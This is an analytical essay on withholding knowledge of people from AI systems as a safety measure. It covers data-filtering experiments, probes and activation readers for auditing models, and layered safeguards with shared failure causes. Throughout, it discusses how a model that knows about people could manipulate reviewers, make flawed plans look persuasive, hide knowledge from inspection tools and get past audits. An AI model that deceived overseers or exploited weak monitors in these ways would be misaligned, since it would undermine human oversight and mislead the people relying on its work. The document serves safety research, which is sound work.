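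The timing objection is harder to dismiss, because known attacks let a sandboxed program read memory it should not see by measuring how long operations take. Davidad expects full determinism, as in the environments that run blockchain contracts, to rule this out. A commenter replied that any overlooked irregularity might serve as a crude clock, and that current AI needs thousands of operations to run in parallel. Neither persuaded the other. Davidad concedes that laboratories take neither precaution by default, and that the usual web-scale datasets are assembled with nowhere near enough care.

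### A Go program, a transit designer and a chemistry model

Davidad's model case is a Go program that learns only from the rules and from games against itself. The rules may carry a trace of the people who made them, since octopus minds might have preferred another board, but the trace is tiny and never grows. Every game follows from the same rules, so greater capability would not help the program learn more about people. The protection would last until somebody supplied human data, most likely by putting the program on a public server. Human opponents' moves show how far ahead people read and what they overlook when short of time, and a program that learned to set traps for them would have a narrow model of humans.

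*Thoughts on Human Models* describes a hypothetical AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers test it on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented cities, and then have to decide whether to trust it with the real one. This system fails Davidad's standard from the first training example, because the task is about people. Passenger counts show when people work and sleep, and the response to a fare rise shows how they weigh money against time. Data from the invented cities also reveals information about people, because people invented those cities.

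The counts mostly show how crowds behave, which by Gorman and Armstrong's argument doesn't establish what people want or where they go wrong. They would be of little help in persuading an official to approve a bad design. The reviews are the greater danger, because developers who reject a flawed design and debug the system until the flaw disappears may only be selecting for flaws they can't see. *Thoughts on Human Models* considers this a weaker pressure than a system that models its reviewers directly. Arithmetic supports that, since choosing the best of 1,000 versions passes on at most log₂ 1000, or about ten, bits of information about the choosers. For the transit designer, the number of design reviews would therefore be more informative than the number of months.

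The chemistry model reads a laboratory's logs. Taken literally, Davidad's standard would exclude chemistry, since Bohr atoms would react differently. A developer who worries only about people can apply a milder test and ask whether the log would look the same if another kind of mind had run the same reactions. Much of an ordinary log would look different. The timestamps show lunch breaks and weekends, and readings taken by eye cluster on round numbers. A chemist may also repeat a disappointing run three times but accept a pleasing one at once. This is a human irrationality, the grade that did the most harm in the toy recommender.

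Developers can remove names, times and notes from the data, take readings by instrument and let a program choose the experiments. The choice of research subject is harder to hide, because records from a laboratory that has made thousands of painkillers still show that somebody is in pain.

For the chemistry model, growing capability is the main threat to this protection. A weak model would treat the archive's repeated runs as noise, but a stronger one might see from the same records that someone was hoping for a result. The routes can also combine. If an employee uploads the staff handbook, its shifts and sign-off rules could help the model interpret years of records it had already read. Developers waiting to see the model ask questions or gather data would have no warning.

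### Telling when the period has ended

By 2021 Garrabrant's strongest reason to avoid human models was that overseers could more easily detect an AI thinking about people than an AI manipulating them. Manipulative thinking draws on the same knowledge as honest thinking about people and may differ from it only in purpose. When Garrabrant calls modelling "close" to manipulation here, he means that an overseer would struggle to tell them apart. He also believes one could turn into the other, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

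Shah agreed, though he was far more hopeful about overseeing systems that do model people. A ban on human modelling also suits some systems better than others. Overseers could apply it to the Go program, but a system that designs transit has to model passengers, so its overseers would again have to judge the purpose of that modelling.

Reading what a system writes will not be enough to decide when the protection can end. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey takes this as a reason to inspect models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing an input. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from the activations.

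A comment under Christiano's 2021 post on hiding information explains why it is hard to build a probe that detects whether an AI system contains knowledge of people. Suppose developers train a probe to answer questions about people from a system's activations. If the probe answers well, the knowledge may come from the system, or the probe may have learned the answers during its own training. Developers could give the probe too little time or computing power to learn them, but it might then be unable to read knowledge that the system stores in a tangled form. The usual remedy is to test for something random that the probe can't learn in advance. This doesn't work for human nature, because nobody can rerun the training in worlds where people are different.

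Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced both kinds of error in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a study of methods in which one language model, the reader, puts another model's activations into words. They invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained the model under study, but not the reader, on these facts. The reader then got every question about these people wrong, so an inspector would have concluded that the model had learned none of the facts. Next they trained the reader on the facts and gave it activations from a model that had never been trained on them. The correct score was now zero, but the reader gave the right answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Guessing explains part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers. The rest came from the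 reader's own training, and an inspector would have attributed it to the wrong model.

This is worse with a strictly restricted system. A reader has to write in human language, so it was probably trained on human text and has learned a lot about people from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from copies of the model under study, using one to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions include a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it, which is what an overseer would want to catch. But a copy of a model trained only on formal proofs cannot write such descriptions, so its developers would have to use a reader from another family of models. When Li and colleagues trained one family to read another, the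 reader got at most 20% right on any kind of question, compared with 41% to 84% for a reader from the same family.

Rebuilding an activation from its description is a weak check on whether the description is accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder that started out from implausible statements and ended up rebuilding activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. Neuronpedia (2026), which helped release the tools, warns that they can confabulate.

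Other researchers train "activation oracles", language models that answer questions about another model's activations. These could wrongly suggest that a system is safe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle may fail to mention particular concepts even when the activations contain them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers are plain sentences that don't show how certain they are. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't thinking about its reviewers.

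It also matters when the overseer looks. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to deny knowing a secret. Tools that read the models' activations generally helped an auditor find the secret, but less so when the auditor asked about it directly, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret. Overseers should therefore read a system's activations while it works on tasks where knowledge about people would help, not only during interviews. As a control, the study applied the same tools to the model before it was trained on the secret, and they gave the auditor almost no help. A developer could likewise save a copy of a restricted system before its first use and compare later readings with readings from that copy. This would expose what the system had learned since, but not what leaked in during training.

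Developers can also make some facts about people random. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin each morning to decide which of two reviewers will check the system's work, and withholds the result from both the system and the probe. The probe trains on past days and then predicts the toss from each new day's activations. If it is right on at least 15 of 20 days, which would happen by luck about 2% of the time, information about the reviewers has very probably reached the system, since the probe had no other source. A probe that does no better than chance proves much less, because a system could understand people in general very well without knowing who was on duty.

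## How long withheld knowledge has stayed withheld in experiments

Three research teams have trained language models with one subject missing and then measured how hard it was for the models to learn it afterward. One team removed biology relevant to biological weapons. The other two removed medicine, and both listed psychology and psychiatry among the topics to keep. None of the teams withheld knowledge of people, and their models were trained on a great deal of text about human life, so applying the results to human data takes some care.

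### Removing biological-threat knowledge

*Deep Ignorance*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes the biggest of these experiments. O'Brien and his colleagues studied models whose developers publish the weights, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. They asked whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to corrupt. To find out, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full corpus and some on filtered versions.

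The filter's first stage was a blocklist of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. It flagged any training document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the corpus. The stronger version of the filter removed every flagged document. The weaker version did the same for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. A reminder to cover your cough, for example, could pass the classifier even if it mentioned pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

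The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a harder format, in which the model is never shown the options together and the team checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format, but did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

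Next the team tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the documents behind the blocklist. It went through the set twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout this attack, which was longer than any the team found in earlier work. The attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a lack of computing power would not stop a determined attacker. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a lack of good text might stop one, since the documents and test questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

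Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biology. The same articles quickly undid an alternative safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Filtering's resistance to this fine-tuning helps a developer who withholds biology and wants customers to be able to adapt the model, but not one who withholds human data, because an encyclopaedia is full of information about people and fine-tuning on it would supply the missing subject.

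Filtering was a much weaker safeguard once the models were given the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. Both filtered and unfiltered models then did well. Filtered models with circuit breaking added failed the questions even when they could read the abstract. The combination also better resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples and direct tampering with the model's activations. But when an attacker both fine-tuned a model and showed it the abstract, none of the defences worked.

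The team had a language model rewrite the biology documents to make them false, expecting false beliefs to interfere with true ones. Instead, fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores. The team suspects that the documents gave the models enough familiarity with the subject to guess better on the test. Fiction might similarly help models guess about people, even though its characters are invented.

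### Measuring the delay in compute

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how far a filter sets a model back. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and compared two ways of removing medicine from those pages. Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier labels as medical, while token filtering deletes only the medical words. Only about 23% of pages contained no medical tokens, and the pages that the document classifier deleted were about half medical. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left some medical text in.

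Their main measure is loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Write L_f(C) for the medical loss of a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C, and L_b(C) for that of an unfiltered one. Given a filtered model trained with compute C_f, they found the smaller amount C_b at which an unfiltered model does equally well. The compute slowdown S is the ratio of the two:

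L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f),  S = C_f / C_b

For the largest models, S was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the stricter form of token filtering. An unfiltered model trained for $1 would therefore predict medical articles as well as a model trained for $7,000 with that token filtering.

The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. Loss usually falls as a power of compute, and Rathi and Radford found that medical loss fell with a smaller exponent in filtered models. If L_b = aC^(−α) and L_f = bC^(−β), with β smaller than α, then

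S = (b/a)^(1/α) × C_f^(1 − β/α)

The last exponent is positive, so S rises with every increase in compute. Even so, the formula describes a delay rather than prevention, because as long as β is above zero, the filtered model keeps getting better at medicine and can reach any fixed level of skill with enough compute.

A large slowdown can also correspond to a modest difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Suppose, for illustration, that an unfiltered model's loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. A 30-fold slowdown then means that the filtered model's medical loss is only about 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means that it is about 56% higher.

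Other tests do confirm that the models lacked medical knowledge. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Their written answers to medical questions were often nonsense. Asked how adults usually get botulism, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media instead of contaminated food. Token filtering slightly lowered the models' performance in biology, the closest subject they were supposed to keep, but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

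Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject is harder to control when the subject comes up. They fine-tuned their largest models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. On new questions, the model trained with the stricter token filtering declined medical ones twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in wrongly declining others. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the token-filtered model because it only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it hadn't.

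The same lack of knowledge made finer distinctions harder. Small probes could detect from a token-filtered model's activations whether a text was medical, but they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. If the same held for knowledge of people, developers could train a restricted system to stop whenever a task involved people, but they could not expect it to distinguish a request for a polite reminder from a request for a threatening one.

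### How little text can close the gap

A slowdown measured in compute assumes that the filtered model never gets the missing text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a similar corpus, trained models of up to about a billion weights on the rest, and then fine-tuned them on medical articles from the PubMed database. They counted the tokens each model needed before it predicted new PubMed text as accurately as an unfiltered model of the same size.

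They also tried a stronger defence than filtering, which they call suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in reverse on some of the deleted medical pages, changing the weights so that the model predicted those pages less well. This added about 2% to the training compute.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
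|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

The filtered model caught up within two or three fine-tuning steps of about 41,000 tokens each. That is roughly 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, the length of one novel. With suppression, the largest model caught up after about 51 steps, or about twenty novels' worth of text.

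The first column shows that the amount of medical text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the models grew ninefold, which complicates the finding that filtering works better at larger scale. Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern in their fine-tuning tests, where larger models needed less medical text relative to their pretraining data. Measured in compute, a larger filtered model is further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but it learns faster once it is trained on medical text, and this faster learning matters more to a developer worried about leaks.

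Suppression cannot produce a model that has never encountered human data, because the model has to process the forbidden text in order to get worse at it. A laboratory could still use suppression on a model that already reads human writing, to weaken its grasp of one narrow topic.

### Why one team counted in hundreds of millions

Glarou and Jaggi needed 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering, while *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to about 300 million tokens. The figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, but they come from very different experiments.

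| | *Deep Ignorance* | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject withheld | Biology relevant to weapons | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion training tokens | 1.03 billion weights, about 21 billion training tokens |
| Filter | Removes pages with at least two blocked terms, about 8% of documents | Removes the most medical pages, 20% of all tokens |
| Learning rate in the attack | One fixed value | The fastest of several, chosen for each model |
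| Measure of recovery | Answers to exam questions | Prediction of medical articles |
| What the token count marks | The end of the attack | The moment the model caught up |

Scale explains some of the difference. The larger model had a wider gap to close because its unfiltered counterpart was trained on far more text. As a share of each model's pretraining data, 305 million tokens is about 0.055% and 0.10 million is about 0.0005%, which reduces the factor from 3,000 to a little over 100.

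The measure of recovery probably explains much of the rest. Before any fine-tuning, the largest document-filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's study had a PubMed loss only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. It could close a gap that small by picking up the vocabulary and phrasing of medical abstracts, without learning much medicine. Their test of medical knowledge supports this. It measured loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. Fine-tuning the filtered model with 521 million weights until it matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text did not make it better at answering these questions. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above when the two matched on PubMed text.

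A gap of 1.54 means that the filtered model gave each token of the correct answer, on average, about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Matching the loss therefore does not mean matching the capability, and the 0.10 million figure overstates how quickly medical knowledge returned. The suppressed model of the same size did learn some medicine on the way, narrowing its gap on the questions from 5.33 to 2.32, but that took 1.58 million tokens and left it further behind than the model that had only been filtered.

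The larger figure may mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating how much training an attack needs. The success of a fine-tuning attack depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest rate for every model, and cite earlier work in which stronger attacks defeated safeguards that had seemed durable. *Deep Ignorance* used a single rate throughout, and acknowledges that other attacks would probably recover more. Its attack failed with 300 million tokens, but a better one might succeed with far fewer.

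So neither figure is a general estimate of how long knowledge stays withheld. Developers who fear that a system will pick up the style of a subject should plan around the smaller figure. If they fear only that it will learn hard facts, they can hope for considerably more, though nobody has established how much. Style is a large part of the danger with knowledge of people, because a system that has learned how a trusted colleague phrases a request can use that to do harm before it knows any psychology.

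### From compute to years

Developers who plan to use the delay need a figure in years. Suppose the compute behind the leading models grows by a factor of g each year. A filtered model with slowdown S performs on the withheld subject like an unfiltered model trained with S times less compute, which the leading laboratories would have built t years earlier, where g^t = S. Therefore

t = ln S / ln g

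The right g is the growth in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more and faster chips. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts growth in raw training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. Effective compute must grow faster than raw compute if methods are improving at all. For example, if better methods double the value of each unit of compute every year, g is 10.

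Growth could also slow. Epoch AI notes that part of the increase has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that extending runs beyond about nine months will probably not help. Laboratories may reach that limit in about 2027. Fivefold annual growth would then fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

| Yearly growth g | What it stands for | Lag at S = 30 | Lag at S = 7,000 |
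|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Raw compute, once training runs stop getting longer | 2.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 4 | Low end of the range for raw compute | 2.5 years | 6.4 years |
| 5 | Central estimate for raw compute | 2.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 6 | High end of the range for raw compute | 1.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 | Fivefold raw growth, with methods doubling in efficiency | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |

The choice of filter affects the lag more than the uncertainty about g does. Raising g from 4 to 10 cuts the lag by 40%, while switching from document filtering to token filtering multiplies it by 2.6.

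These lags measure how old the filtered model's knowledge of the subject is. Whether that makes the model safe depends on how dangerous unfiltered models were that many years earlier. At the end of 2026, a lag of 2.1 years would give a system the understanding of people that leading models had in the autumn of 2024, when chatbots were already fluent conversationalists. A lag of 5.5 years would give it the understanding they had in the middle of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. If the harmful level m* lies between the two, document filtering gives no protection and token filtering gives some.

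The calculation holds S fixed, although Rathi and Radford found that it grows. If their power laws continued to hold, the skill of filtered models would advance by β/α years each calendar year. If β were half of α, a ratio invented for illustration, filtered models that started 2.1 years behind would take 4.2 years to reach the level unfiltered models had at the start. But S might instead shrink. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful shown to them in use.

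Experiments on models this small can't rule this out. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the largest model in the study took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest known runs, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than a million times as many. The conversion to years applies a slowdown found in small models to growth among the largest ones.

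Estimates of the delay also assume that the model gets no new data. Rathi and Radford found that document filtering set a model back by about two years, measured by loss on PubMed articles. Glarou and Jaggi, who also used PubMed loss, found that fine-tuning on about one novel's worth of medical text undid the effect of document filtering. The models and filters differ, so the comparison is rough, but a delay in years is meaningful only if developers keep the system away from the subject.

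### What carries over to knowledge of people

All three teams found that measures taken during pretraining last longer than those added to a finished model. Rathi and Radford, for instance, needed 13 times as much medical text to undo their stricter token filtering as to undo a leading method for removing knowledge afterwards. There is no obvious reason this would be limited to medicine and biology. A laboratory that wants a system without knowledge of people should filter from the start of pretraining, because filtering that began 40% of the way through was about ten times less effective.

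The size of the delay is much less likely to carry over. Filters are very sensitive to mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time, and deliberately adding even a few more errors sharply reduced the slowdown. Their target, medical text, was clear enough to tell a sentence about inserting a catheter from one about cheese. A classifier for knowledge of people would have no such boundary to learn. For example, a programming tutorial which warns that beginners often forget the last item in a list is about computers, but it also records something people tend to overlook.

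In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering worked on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well on toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. The team hypothesizes that filtering suits exact knowledge but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up without any particular document. The result is discouraging because toxic text is the closest thing to social data in any of these experiments.

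A filter could probably remove a precise fact about people, such as the size of the effect in a famous experiment on loss aversion. The general knowledge that people dislike losing what they already have would probably be harder to remove, because it turns up in advertisements, divorce stories and football reports.

A model can also learn a subject from scattered passages that nobody intended as training in it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained on millions of English web pages. A few of the pages contained a little French. In one, a speaker says in English that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no fool. Radford and colleagues found only about 10 megabytes of such passages, roughly twenty novels' worth, yet they could get basic French out of the model. Rathi and Alec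 Radford, who also worked on the GPT-2 study, give this as a reason to filter by token rather than by document.

Token filtering suits stray French phrases because an English page still makes sense without them, but it is hard to see what would be left of a page with every trace of human thought removed. If such traces are as common as they seem, a filter for knowledge of people would face the GPT-2 problem on every page of ordinary text, and the model would have vastly more than 10 megabytes to learn from. An attacker could also restore this knowledge easily by downloading novels, whereas restoring dangerous biology requires finding or writing specialist documents.

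These are reasons to expect little from filtering people out of an otherwise ordinary corpus. But the experiments may underestimate how long knowledge would stay withheld from a system built on formal proofs or simulated physics. Every filtered model in them already had a full command of English and knew plenty of science, so a novel's worth of medical text only had to fill a gap in what it understood. GPT-2 likewise could draw on its English in learning French. A system that had never seen a human language would learn much less from its first novel, and might need to read an enormous amount of text before it understood any of it. How much would depend on how good it was at finding structure in unfamiliar data, which is what developers would be training it to do.

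The experiments are most informative about the narrow proposal to withhold alignment research and details of safety tests. Like knowledge about biological threats, that material is specialised, fairly easy to recognise and confined to a small share of documents. Rathi and Radford mention this use and expect their results to extend to it.

Researchers could test knowledge of people directly without a frontier laboratory. They could train a small model on proofs, simulations and instrument readings, then add human writing in measured amounts and record after each addition how well the model predicts what people choose, believe or overlook. The target would be the performance of an ordinary model of the same size. The test should measure predictions of behaviour as well as loss on text, because the two measures diverged so much for medicine. It should also be repeated at several model sizes,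 because the most worrying trend in the existing data is that larger models needed less text to catch up.

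## How withholding combines with other safeguards

In one of these experiments, about a novel's worth of medical text undid the effect of filtering. A developer who withholds human data would therefore be unwise to rely on that alone. Safety engineers seldom rely on a single barrier. The operators of a nuclear plant buy reliable equipment, install instruments to detect failures, and plan for emergencies that the instruments don't prevent. Engineers often picture safeguards as stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

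According to the second key update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), AI developers also combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of any one does less damage. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse. The individual layers are still weak. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the 2026 edition of the safety report, says that current measures do not reliably prevent harm.

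### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against an AI manipulating its users, and each misses 10% of attempts. If the misses are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, all three will miss 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Dung and Mai show that the benefit of combining safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion times, far less often than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. But if the ten always fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

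Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Engineers often describe the middle ground with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of slides for engineering students in Norway, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

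P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 10%, the model gives the following results.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

In the right-hand column, the fourth safeguard barely helps. Adding more of the same sort could never bring the figure below 2%, because the first term does not depend on n. A much less reliable safeguard would help more if it failed for different reasons. Adding one that misses half of all attempts, but shares no cause of failure with the other three, would cut the figure from 2.05% to about 1%. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques that fail in unusual conditions over techniques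 that fail less often but at the same time as the others. Withholding human data could therefore be worthwhile even if it were unreliable.

A β of 20% is higher than engineers usually assign to hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, produces values of 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators. An older checklist gives values from about 0.1% to 30%. For a first analysis of a nuclear plant, the IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests 10%, a value presumed to be conservative. Nobody has estimated β for AI safeguards. The hardware values may be too low for them, because an AI, unlike a pump, may get better at defeating its safeguards. But the model is too pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause defeats every safeguard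 at once.

Making the safeguards different reduces β, but people can overestimate how different they are. Analysts normally assume that fully diverse components won't fail from a common cause, though the IAEA warns them to check for identical parts inside. It also cites a study of the Surry nuclear plant, where two of the backup feedwater pumps were driven by electric motors and the third by a turbine. The study's analysts found that steam getting into the pumps could disable all three.

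### Causes that withholding shares with other safeguards

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared failure into a root cause, which triggers it, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. For AI safeguards, the obvious root cause is growing capability, and the coupling factor is that each safeguard relies on the system being unable to do something. Withholding works only while the system can't infer what people are like from the evidence it has, and review works only while people can follow what the system produces. A sufficiently capable system might defeat both.

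Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They judged that extreme or sudden growth in capability could undermine most of the techniques, and that all but one would be at risk of failing if systems generalised dangerously from their alignment training. The cheapest techniques, which fit easily into the way companies already train models, shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument and published findings rather than new experiments.

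Withholding human data was not among the seven techniques they assessed, but their conditions can easily be applied to it. The table sets a rough assessment of it beside their verdicts on two other techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Representation engineering finds the patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.

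| Condition | RLHF | Representation engineering | Withholding human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a large cost | Holds up | Holds up | Fails, if the loss of usefulness is large |
| Capability grows very far or very suddenly | Fails | Holds up | Fails |
| The model becomes deceptive early in training | Fails | Fails | Helps, while the model knows too little about people to deceive them well |
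| AI systems collude | Holds up | Holds up | Fails, if another system shares what it knows about people |
| Narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly | Fails | Holds up | Probably holds up, since the "evil" personas behind this come from pretraining text |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Fails | Holds up | Holds up, since it does not depend on anyone's judgement of the work |
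| Alignment training generalises badly | Fails | Fails | Holds up, since it involves no alignment training |

In the table, RLHF and withholding human data cover each other's weaknesses, except that both fail when capability grows suddenly. But a developer can't fully combine them, because RLHF relies on people's ratings, which are human data. Representation engineering avoids this problem and covers every weakness of withholding except its cost. However, it locates a model's concept of honesty by showing the model examples of honesty, and a model trained on formal proofs may have no such concept.

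A shared cause can do a lot of damage without making every safeguard fail. Imagine a 10% chance that a system is much more capable than its developers realise. In the ordinary case, each of three safeguards misses 5% of attempts at manipulation. If the system is more capable than expected, each misses 55%. The average is still 10% per safeguard, as in the earlier example, but the chance that all three miss is

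0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 1.7%

which is about 17 times the figure for independent failures. Developers who had tested the safeguards only in the ordinary case would expect 0.05³, or about 0.01%, so they would think themselves more than a hundred times safer than they were. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the true figure to 0.9%. That is a much larger improvement than in the beta-factor table, because here the shared cause weakens the safeguards without defeating them outright.

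In this example, the failure of one safeguard should considerably lower a developer's confidence in the others. If the developer catches the system getting past a single safeguard, the chance that the system is more capable than expected rises from 10% to 0.055/0.10 = 55%. The chance that any other safeguard misses the next attempt rises from 10% to about 33%. A developer who repaired only the safeguard that failed would be ignoring most of the evidence.

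Safeguards can also share mundane causes of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's list of coupling factors includes the same staff and the same procedures, and the older checklist gives operating procedures more weight than physical separation. If one team defines human data and uses that definition both to filter the training corpus and to test the filter, the test will miss whatever the filter missed. A second team with its own definition would be a cheap remedy. Growth in capability is a harder cause to remove, since the only sure way is to stop upgrading the system.

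### Why ignorance of people makes audits more reliable

Some safeguards work better on a system that lacks a model of humans. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models resisted more attacks when the team added circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford found it easier to train a model to decline medical questions when it had never learned medicine. Withholding knowledge of people may help audits most, in which people check the system's work before using it.

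Suppose the transit designer from *Thoughts on Human Models* produces plans for the invented cities that all look good to the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether to trust it with the real city depends heavily on whether it models people. A designer without a human model can hardly produce a plan that looks good unless the plan is good, but one with a human model could also find out what reviewers approve of and aim for that. The danger is greatest where a plan that merely looks good is easier to devise than a sound one.

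Some invented numbers show how much the reviewers' approval is worth. Say half of the system's plans are good and the reviewers approve 90% of those. If the system does not model people, the reviewers also approve 20% of the bad plans. If it does, it has learned to make bad plans persuasive and they approve 80% of them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved plan is good is

Without a human model: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82%

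With a human model: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%

In the second case, the reviewers did little better than chance, though they judged the good plans just as well as in the first case and felt just as confident.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam. An exam score is a fair measure of what a student knows if the student learned the material. But if the student worked through past papers, the score measures how good they are at passing exams, and it becomes a worse measure of their knowledge as it rises. A human model serves as the AI's past papers. The comparison also fits the narrower proposal to keep alignment research and test protocols out of the training data, which would remove the past papers for one particular exam but still let the system learn how examiners think.

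Withholding human data may also make audits harder, because a system that doesn't know what reviewers find confusing can't tailor its explanations to them. Reviewers may then struggle to follow correct plans and reject some of them, which wastes time but is safer than approving bad plans.

Withholding makes audits more effective, but a single event can undermine both safeguards. If the system acquires a human model without anyone noticing, withholding has failed and the audit is also weaker. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this. Averaged over both possibilities, reviewers approve 26% of bad plans, so a developer who assumed the safeguards were independent would put the chance that both fail on a bad plan at 0.10 × 0.26 = 2.6%. The correct figure is 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%, because reviewers approve 80% of bad plans from a system that models people. The audit is still better than it would be without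 withholding, but it is not an independent backup. An automatic test of the finished plan, such as a passenger-flow simulation that the system has never seen, would be closer to independent.

### Human feedback as a source of knowledge about people

Feedback on results need not reveal much about people. If a physics model predicts that a compound boils at 80 degrees and a thermometer reads 83, the correction gives the model information about the compound. But a reviewer who criticizes a system's reasoning, by writing that a step looks evasive or that an assumption needed defending, shows the system what people notice and what makes them suspicious.

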